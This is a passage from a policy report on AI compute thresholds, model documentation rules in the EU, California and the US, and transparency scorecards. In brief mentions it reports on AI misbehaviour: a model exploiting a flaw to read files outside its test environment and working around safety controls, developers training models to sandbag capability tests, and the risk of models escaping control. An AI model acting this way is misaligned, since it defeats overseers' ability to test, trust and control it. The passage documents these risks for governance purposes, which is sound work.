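In both forecasts, the count grows faster each year. Epoch AI's forecast is probably too low for thresholds far behind the frontier, because it includes only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or attract many users. Neither forecast directly measures the work for regulators, because a developer with several covered models can reuse much of its testing and paperwork. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

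Thresholds could also distort what developers build. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, suggest that some developers might stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation, leaving their models more prone to error and bias than if training had continued. They give no example of this happening. A company competing for the lead could hardly do this without falling behind, but one building a mid-sized model might.

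### Hooker's objection and the replies

Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds in their present form were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops language models.

Much of the essay's evidence comes from a public leaderboard of open models, where models with fewer than 13 billion parameters increasingly beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker credits better data and training methods. But the comparison is weaker evidence about compute than it looks, because a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one, and the smaller models that won were often newer. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the leading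 language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, even though smaller models sometimes beat larger ones.

Hooker also argues that nobody can predict well enough which abilities appear at which scale to know where to put the threshold. Neither the EU nor the United States had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a nearby number. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, for example, the early models could do almost no arithmetic, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses the same case to argue that regulators have a reason to examine the largest models closely, since larger models can acquire abilities that nobody expected. The two positions are compatible, because this reason holds even if unpredictability undermines confidence in any particular threshold.

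Some of Hooker's other points concern harms that thresholds were never meant to address. Toxic output and leaks of memorised personal data occur in models far below 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler agree, and would deal with such harms through rules on all models or on particular uses, such as hiring. They say Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what a threshold is for.

Hooker was right in 2024 that the laws did not define how to count FLOP, which left room for manipulation. The Commission's guidelines have since settled most of this for the EU, but the state laws still leave it largely undefined. Hooker's broader complaint, that a fixed number doesn't suit a relationship between compute and risk that changes every year, has held up well. Heim and Koessler themselves expect thresholds to need updating.

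### Other ways to choose the models

Hooker proposed both a threshold that moves automatically with the models released each year, and a risk index that combines several measures. Others would replace compute or add a second test.

| Trigger | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | A finished model and an agreed test | Developers cannot know in advance whether the law covers them, and poor testing misses abilities |
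| Threshold relative to other models | Current compute figures for the largest model or for a whole year's releases | A dangerous model drops out once others overtake it |
| Compute adjusted for better algorithms | An agreed measure of algorithmic progress | No such measure exists |
| Company revenue or spending | Company accounts | A well-funded start-up escapes, while a large company's harmless models may be covered |
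| Number of users | Usage data after release | The figure comes too late for testing before release, and ignores dangerous models with few users |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but if the results trigger legal requirements, developers have an incentive to do badly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that developers could train a model to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, and that different testers may reach different conclusions about the same model. Proving that a model lacks an ability is also much harder than proving that it has one. The article therefore recommends using compute to decide whom to test and capability results to decide what happens next.

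A relative threshold would solve the problem of more and more models crossing a fixed one. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the largest model's compute. With Grok 4 as the largest, that would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and most of the models on Epoch AI's list would no longer qualify. But a model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as dangerous after a rival trains a bigger one. Under Hooker's version, based on a percentile of the year's models, developers also wouldn't know whether their model qualified until they knew what everyone else had released.

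Researchers use "effective compute" to mean compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, much as prices are adjusted for inflation. A law could set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP "at 2023 levels", and the actual compute needed to reach it would fall as algorithms improved. Regulators would first have to choose a performance measure for calculating the improvement, and their choice would affect how far that amount fell.

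Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have argued for rules that attach to the company rather than the model. Such rules would avoid several of the gaps above, since a covered company's duties could extend to its distilled models and to models that use a lot of compute after release. The states' $500 million revenue test also applies to companies, but it narrows the law, because a company must meet both the revenue and compute tests before the heavier duties apply. It cannot bring in a dangerous model that the compute threshold missed.

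User numbers suit harms that grow with a product's popularity. The EU's Digital Services Act uses them, imposing extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned, gives user numbers as one possible threshold and advises legislators to decide what a policy is for before choosing its metric. User numbers are a poor guide to the risk of hacking or biological weapons. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of what it could do, so a test based on popularity might well have missed it.

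*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why laws keep using them. The EU has gone furthest towards combining compute with other measures. Its criteria for designating a model below 10^25 FLOP include the number of users and the quality and size of the training data.

### Who can move the threshold

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold through delegated acts "when necessary" for it to "reflect the state of the art". The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons, but gives no formula or timetable.

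The article also doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down, and Heim and Koessler give reasons for both. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But better algorithms and cheaper chips also bring powerful models within reach of smaller companies, so the rules burden more developers, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler also consider what regulators have learned about the danger of existing models and how well society has adapted to them, which the article leaves out.

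California's compute threshold is in the statute, so the Department of Technology can only recommend changes in its yearly review, and the legislature would have to make them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update its thresholds directly. New York and Illinois also have their thresholds in statute, though New York has already amended its definition once. A fixed date for review probably helps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey which found that US federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval.

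The EU is under pressure to raise its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That was roughly the compute used to train frontier models when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, but it is now a fiftieth of the largest known training run, and the Act is meant to cover models that match or exceed "the most advanced". Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* on 9 April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to a change.

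The best argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is algorithmic progress. If compute efficiency has doubled every nine months since GPT-4's release in March 2023, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 performs like one trained with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in March 2023, or about 15 times GPT-4's compute. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would release models well beyond GPT-4 from the presumption of systemic risk. Compute figures cannot show whether that would be reckless, because the answer depends on how dangerous models of that class have turned out to be.

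At present, the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has to show that the model does not belong in the top class. If the threshold were raised to 10^26, the Commission could still designate such models one by one, but it would bear the burden of proof.

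## What model documentation should contain

Once a law covers a model, its developer must describe the model in writing. The laws differ on what the description must contain and who may read it, but many of the required fields correspond to those in the model card proposed in 2018.

### The nine parts of the original model card

Mitchell and colleagues divided the card into nine parts, which developers could adapt to the model in question.

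| Part | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The main uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | The groups of people, equipment and surroundings that might affect how well the model works |
| Metrics | The measures of error, the reasons for choosing them, and the score at which the model decides yes or no |
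| Evaluation data | The test datasets, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least how the data was spread across groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Test results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to life or health, and the safeguards used |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, and further testing that the results call for |

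Warning labels on food and toys inspired the entry for out-of-scope uses. A developer might write that its text classifier is not for passages shorter than 100 tokens.

Breaking results down by factor matters because an overall score can hide a serious failure. Suppose a developer tests a face detector on 900 photographs of people with lighter skin and 100 of people with darker skin. The detector misses 2% of the lighter-skinned faces and 20% of the darker-skinned ones. Overall, it misses 38 of 1,000 faces, or 3.8%, and a buyer who sees only that figure will think it works well for everyone. Car safety testers learned this late, adopting dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

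Mitchell and colleagues also wanted model cards to report results for combinations of groups. They cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which Emma DeGraffenreid argued that the company discriminated against Black women. The judges noted that General Motors hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so separate figures for sex and race hid the problem.

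The choice of error measure also matters, because a surveillance operator wants a system that rarely misses its target, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommended publishing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized. Their smile detector, for example, missed real smiles more often in men than in women, so they thought it was better suited to an app that picks out happy moments than to one that has to detect when nobody is smiling.

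A model's results can depend as much on the conditions of use as on the people it is used on. A face detector's accuracy may vary with the camera, the lighting and even the humidity. The card therefore lists the factors that probably matter separately from those the developer has tested. The smile detector's card lists skin type as a likely source of error and shows that the test dataset had no labels for it, so a buyer can see that its effect was not tested.

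### A model with no single intended use

Several of these parts work badly for a general-purpose model. The smile detector's developers could list its uses in a few lines, but a large language model has too many for that, because customers will use it to draft contracts, repair software and ask about their illnesses. Developers often publish an acceptable use policy, which mostly lists what customers may not do. The EU's documentation form lets a developer describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts.

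Results are also harder to break down for a general-purpose model. The smile detector had one task and was tested on two factors, age and gender. A general-purpose model has many tasks, each of which can be combined with every language and every group of people, and no developer can test more than a small fraction of the combinations. Developers often compare configurations instead, such as the model with and without its safeguards, or its answers to single questions and its answers in long conversations. These configurations are conditions of use in Mitchell and colleagues' sense, but comparing them shows little about which people the model works badly for.

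Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to use public test datasets so that others could repeat the tests. But training data drawn from much of the web may include a public test and its answers, so a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Readers therefore need to know how the tests relate to the training data, and developers can report this incorrectly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that, of the questions in ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, the company had trained the model only on the public training set. Anthropic later corrected this to say that the training data had also included questions from the public test set. It replaced a chart of public-test scores with scores from a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

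The developer of a general-purpose model also knows less about the consequences of failure, because these depend on whether a downstream developer uses the model to summarise meetings or screen job applicants. The downstream developer, in turn, knows less about how the model was built. Each needs information from the other, which is one reason the EU does not rely on a single public document.

### The EU's three sets of readers

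The law firm Kennedys divides the EU's documentation duties by reader: the AI Office, downstream developers and the public. Annex XI of the AI Act lists what goes in the technical file a developer keeps for the AI Office, and Annex XII lists the information for downstream developers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, combines the two lists in one form. Developers that sign the chapter also commit to keeping the information up to date and, according to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, to protecting its quality, integrity and security.

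Each field in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has boxes marking who may see it. The table shows some of the main fields.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| General description of the architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
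| Training methods and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Broad types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

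Model developers should give downstream developers the documentation meant for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office has to request the documentation meant for it, state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, typically to check a high-risk product that one company built on another's model. Officials must keep what they receive confidential and protect trade secrets.

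The less precise figures protect developers but limit what national authorities and downstream developers can learn. A national authority that knows only that a model's training compute is around 10^25 FLOP can't tell whether the model is barely above the systemic-risk threshold or well past it. Annex XII lists the number of parameters among the information downstream developers should receive, but the form gives them only one of eight ranges, the highest of which is "more than a trillion". The recommended written answers are also short, at 20 words for the architecture, 200 for the reasons behind the main design choices and 400 for the training process.

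The form has no field for test results or known failures, which took up much of the original model card. This is odd, since the Act requires developers to give downstream developers a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations. The Code partly makes up for the omission by committing developers to answer downstream developers' further questions, normally within 14 days, though a small company may not know what to ask.

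For models with systemic risk, the second part of Annex XI also requires developers to document their evaluation methods and results, their adversarial testing, and any changes they made to align the model (make it behave as intended). Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, developers put their risk assessments in a separate report to the AI Office. The European Commission describes this chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

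The public is entitled to the least information, only the training-data summary, which is a separate document with its own template. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, identifies the model and links to the company's system cards. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the form. Developers of systemic-risk models also agree to publish a summary of their safety report, but only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

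### California's public report

California's SB 53 takes the opposite approach and makes the main document public. A frontier developer must post its transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model, or of a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report has seven items:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
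- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A developer could fit all this on one page without revealing anything about how well the model works. Smaller frontier developers do not have to disclose anything more to the public in this report.

Large frontier developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their safety framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage through one of a few listed routes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. The summaries need not cover racial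 bias or bad medical advice. The statute sets no minimum level of detail, and a developer that used no outside evaluators need only say so.

A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The trade-secret exception may be broad, because a developer could argue that almost any detail of its training or testing would help a competitor.

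SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition could cover a blog post about safety as well as the report itself. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but these summaries do not go into the public report.

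### Federal purchasing and a federal bill

The federal government can also ask for model documentation when it buys models. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) is a memo to federal agencies on buying large language models. It carries out President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral.

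Agencies must request four things from any company selling them a language model: an acceptable use policy, guides for users, a way to report outputs that break the two principles, and model, system or data cards. The budget office describes the usual contents of these cards as summaries of the training process, known risks and safeguards, and benchmark scores, but it does not prescribe a new card. It acknowledges that few vendors produce all three kinds.

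An agency that needs more assurance, for example for a chatbot that serves the public, can ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters, the vendor's bias tests and any training done abroad. It can also ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal government. Read literally, that includes changes made for the EU AI Act and California's laws. The suggested questions are about accuracy and political bias, so an agency worried about hacking or biological weapons would depend on what the developer had already put in its model card.

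Under the memo, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the weights, and no one has to publish what vendors provide. Agencies often buy through resellers, and the budget office accepts that a reseller can pass on only what the original developer is willing to share. The requests still have some force because an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo excludes national security systems and free open-source models, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

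The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, is a bill that would go further by directing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, to write detailed disclosure rules within a year. Representatives Beyer, Lawler and Jacobs introduced it on 26 March. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that AI companies want a single federal standard in place of several state ones. However, LegiScan's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to a House committee on the day it was introduced.

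Under the bill, developers would have to disclose:

- the sources, size and composition of the training data, and whether the developer collects data from people using the model
- how the developer governs its data
- the model's purposes, foreseeable limitations and risks, past changes and knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends
- how the developer monitors and responds to incidents
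- the languages the model supports
- the developer's efforts to follow federal risk guidance or a published specification of how the model should behave
- results on public or industry-standard benchmarks
- the compute used to train the model and to run it

The bill lists 12 subjects for the benchmark results, including medical questions, weapons, cybersecurity, elections, hiring, loans and vulnerable people. Developers would report the model's precautions for questions on these subjects that carry a higher risk of a false or harmful answer. This is sensible because nobody can list everything people do with a general-purpose model, but legislators can choose the uses where mistakes would do the most harm. The EU form and SB 53 have nothing comparable.

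The bill would put the public information on the developer's website in a form consumers can read, and on a central FTC site in a machine-readable form. Sensitive information would go only to the FTC. Developers could redact material for reasons of security, public safety or compliance with federal law. The bill does not list trade secrets as a reason, though California does. A company that built its model on someone else's would link to the original disclosure and report any significant changes it made.

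The bill would also cover more companies than SB 53. A developer would qualify by meeting any one of several criteria, including training compute above 10^26 operations, more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or strong performance at tasks that could seriously threaten security, public health or civil rights. Fully open-source models would be exempt, even from the data disclosures that the EU requires of them.

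### One system card against the lists

Like SB 53, H.R. 8094 would let a developer meet its duties through a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted users can access it directly. The table compares the card's summary, introduction and contents list with the fields described above.

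| Field | Where it comes from | In Anthropic's card |
|---|---|---|
| Website and contact | SB 53 | Filled, with a link to the support page |
| Release date | SB 53, EU form | The cover has a date |
| Languages | SB 53, H.R. 8094 | Partly filled: the model is "multilingual" and quality varies by language; the card includes two multilingual tests |
| Kinds of output | SB 53, EU form | Filled: text only |
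| Intended uses | Original model card, EU form, SB 53 | No section of its own |
| Restrictions on use | SB 53, EU form | Filled, through a link to the usage policy and an account of who can use Mythos 5.1 |
| Catastrophic-risk assessments and results | SB 53, large developers | Filled at length |
| Role of outside evaluators | SB 53, large developers | Filled: Anthropic ran most tests itself and describes the outside ones |
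| Types and sources of training data | Original model card, EU form, H.R. 8094 | One general paragraph |
| Parameters, amount of data, compute, energy | EU form | No figures in the account of training, and no section on them |
| Results by group of people | Original model card | Tests of social and political bias, but no general breakdown |

The card goes far beyond the legal minimum on safety. It runs to more than 200 pages and has chapters on the model's capabilities, honesty and welfare, which no law requires. Anthropic also reports unfavorable findings. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored internally, and during outside testing it exploited a flaw to read files beyond its test environment.

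The description of the training data is much less detailed. Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then describes its web crawler. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has almost the same paragraph. Comparing the two shows that the knowledge cutoff moved from May to June 2026, but not what else changed in the data. The omission is lawful because SB 53 does not require training-data details and the EU lets developers keep the figures confidential.

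If the field for outside evaluators contains only a one-line mention of testing, readers can't tell whether that testing was an audit. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that outside testing was "consistent with" Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not dramatically sped up the company's AI research. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, was one of the testers. It had 10 business days of access, used five tasks and worked under an unpaid agreement. It drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR also noted that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its findings can support Anthropic's conclusion, but they are not an audit of it.

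Some developers write much less than others. In the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi contrasted Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro with the 150 pages Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, but complained that both companies mentioned tests without giving the results.

### A standard form or free text

Researchers who want to compare models favour a standard form. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight. They proposed that developers of all high-impact models publish a core of 20 to 30 fields, including the exact names of the benchmarks, in a machine-readable format.

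They wanted to add this core to existing cards, because a new framework would compete with those already in use and advice to write better cards would not fix the inconsistent fields. What a form emphasizes depends heavily on who designs it. In their own scoring scheme, safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of the score and energy use makes up 1%, and an environmental regulator would probably choose different weights. They also took Annex IV of the AI Act as their legal baseline, but it covers high-risk AI systems, while Annexes XI and XII cover general-purpose models.

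Free text can record behaviour that a form's designers did not foresee. A form designed in 2018, for example, would have had no field for a model reading files outside its test environment. A long form can also become a box-ticking exercise, a concern similar to the one Gebru and colleagues raised about automated datasheets. A mixture seems best, with fixed fields for release dates, languages, compute and benchmark names, and free text for accounts of how a model misbehaved, which need space and context.

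### Public or confidential

Confidential reporting can get more precise information out of developers. The AI Office can learn a model's training compute to two significant figures, a number that many developers do not publish. Some test details are also dangerous to release, such as the steps of a biological task that the model usefully helped with. But when reports are confidential, outside researchers can't challenge their conclusions and customers can't use them to compare models.

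Mamirov and colleagues judged developers only on public material, arguing that transparency depends on what people can find and check. That test is fair for documents meant to help customers and researchers, but it is too strict as a general rule because a regulator can act on confidential information. H.R. 8094 would sort information into public and private item by item, which looks better than treating a whole document as one or the other. Much would still depend on how the FTC distinguished the two.

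### One document per model or per update

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with every release because the toxicity model they studied had changed drastically between its first and fifth versions. California's SB 53 requires a new report only for a new or "substantially modified" model, so frequent small updates could together change a model a great deal without any one of them requiring a new report. In the EU, developers update the existing file, and under the Code they keep old versions for ten years after the model reaches the market.

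Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but they respond differently to a request about a pathogen because their safeguards differ. A developer can change safeguards after release without retraining the model, so a card that describes only the weights could soon mislead users.

The developer's assessment of risk may also change. In the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from the model acting against its developers' intentions as very low. In August it published a Risk Report, a separate document that covers all its models, and by September it had raised its rating of that risk from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. A customer who had read only the July card would have missed this change. Anthropic publishes a card for every model but issues Risk Reports on a different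 schedule, so readers need both.

Documentation should also include a dated list of corrections, so that anyone who quoted an earlier version can see what was wrong. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June and added a changelog two days later. The company had put the wrong model's name on several charts and misreported the setting at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark.

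### How much test detail is enough

A benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions the test contained. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 62% of the questions correctly on a test of virology knowledge, and that experts averaged 58%. If the test had 100 questions, the margin of error on the model's score is about 9.5 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level, so the model may be no better than the experts. With 1,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about 3 points, and the model's lead is more likely to be real.

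McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM in 2025 to address this problem. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and began with tests of chemical and biological dangers. STREAM covers six matters:

- how the test relates to a real threat, and what score would be worrying
- how the testers built and graded it
- which version of the model they tested, with what safeguards, and how hard they tried to bring out its full ability
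- the model's scores and their uncertainty
- how people perform on the same test
- how the developer got from the results to its conclusion about risk

The third item can change what a result means. If a model refuses every question about pathogens because its safeguards are on, it scores zero. That score shows that the safeguards worked on those questions, but not what the model knows. The final item matters because developers rarely rely on one test, and readers need to know which results would have changed the developer's mind.

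Anthropic's September card reports one result in enough detail for readers to dispute the company's interpretation. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk from covert influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. A sceptic could reply that if a model is too strong for the test to measure, it should count as dangerous until a harder test shows otherwise. Nobody outside the company could have made that objection if Anthropic had published only its conclusion.

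Publishing the questions from a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon, and later models might train on the answers. A developer can withhold the questions and still report how many there were, the grading method, the human scores and the safeguards in place.

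## What published documentation leaves out

Developers were publishing model cards, system cards and technical reports for years before any law required them, and researchers have scored what these documents contain. The best-known scorecard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other US universities have run since 2023. "Foundation model" is an academic term for roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose AI model. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in December 2025. The scores of individual companies show less dramatic changes than these averages, although some companies did stop publishing information they used to publish.

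### How the index scores a company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, looking at one leading model from each. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question worth one point. Thirty-four concern the resources that went into the model, such as data and compute, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens afterwards, including who uses the model and how the company deals with misuse. To earn the point for licensed data, for example, a company has to name its five largest sources by volume, which only IBM did.

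Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers compiled the other six from public documents and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 answers separately, agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or add information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

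Companies earn points on the index for disclosure, not for good conduct. A company that used an enormous amount of water in training would earn the water point by giving the figure. It can also earn some points by explaining that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it. Because a company can publish new facts in its report to the index, a high score doesn't mean that its model card was good at release. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25.

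IBM scored 95 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. The project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists no newer edition.

### How much of the fall is real

The published scores allow a rough breakdown of the 17-point fall. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by about six points, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average by about another eight points. The rest of the fall comes from the departure of five companies that had averaged about 63 in 2024.

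Even the six-point fall is largely due to Mistral, which dropped from 55 to 18. The average of the other eight fell by only about two points, but some of their individual scores changed much more. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72.

Only six companies have been in every edition. All six improved in 2024 and slipped in 2025, but as a group they still scored higher than in 2023.

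| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| Average | 36 | 43 | +7 |

Even for the same companies, scores from the two years are hard to compare because the questions changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and revised the other 36, often to make them harder. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its language model as capable of "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their 2025 scores.

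The rise in 2024 is no easier to interpret. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition but asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so much of the improvement came from the request for reports.

The strongest evidence of a real decline in disclosure is that companies stopped publishing specific facts they used to give. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens and used 6 × 10^23 FLOP. It gave neither figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI once named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider but later stopped naming one. Its GPT-4 system card explained how reviewers and automated filters caught misuse, and when the company would warn, suspend or ban a user. The card for its later model o3 had much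 less on this.

Some of the losses that Wan and colleagues list are more debatable. Meta had previously reported using 16,000 chips. For Llama 4, it instead gave the chip type and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours. The index counts this as a step back because the number of chips is missing, but chip-hours are more useful for estimating training compute than a chip count with no duration.

To keep the questions constant, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the 2025 indicators to both old and new models in *What Carries Forward?*. They examined 41 releases from 17 families of downloadable models, using ChatGPT for a first pass and then checking every score themselves. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Across these comparisons, the later documents lost 38 points and gained 28.

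The decline is modest and may be slightly overstated. Islam and Zaman gave no credit for facts in an earlier report unless the developer had stated that those facts still applied, so some developers may have lost points for not restating them. The study also leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude.

Meta's report on the first version of Llama named the data sources and gave each one's share of the training mix, much as OpenAI had done for GPT-3. By Llama 3.1, Meta was describing in some detail how it had cleaned and filtered the data, but it no longer gave a comparable list of sources.

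### What is missing most often

The gaps in the 2025 index are concentrated in a few subjects.

| Subject | Average share of points earned | What the index found |
|---|---|---|
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% | Eight of the 13 companies earned nothing |
| How people use the model | 25% | No company gave detailed figures on the amount of use |
| Compute, energy and water | 26% | Only IBM and Writer gave the compute for the final training run |
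| Risks | 32% | Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release |
| Safeguards built into the model | 37% | Only three published tests of whether the safeguards worked |
| Capabilities | 40% | Twelve published results, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | Every company listed the uses it permits and prohibits |

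No company reported how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Releasing a model's weights did not guarantee openness about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights but scored below 35.

Other scorecards rank the same companies very differently. For the *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models. xAI, which tied for last in the Stanford index, scored about 80%, among the highest. The Atlas gives most weight to safety, whereas a third of the Stanford points concern data, compute and other resources, about which xAI disclosed almost nothing. Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed a later xAI model than the Stanford index did.

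Even the Atlas found large gaps in safety reporting. Tests for deceptive behaviour were worth four points per model, or 200 across all 50 models, which lost 148 of those points. The models also lost 124 of 200 points on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions drawn from the AI Act. The average was 64%. The Swiss model Apertus 70B, whose developers designed it with the Act in mind, scored highest, with 90.5%. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine companies on what they disclose about changes after release. The average was 44%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 62%. A single transparency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions it is based on.

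### Cards on Hugging Face

Most models come from developers far smaller than these. *What's documented in AI?* surveyed Hugging Face and found that only 44.2% of models had a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 and found cards for 498. The difference between these figures doesn't measure progress, because the earlier survey included thousands of obscure models.

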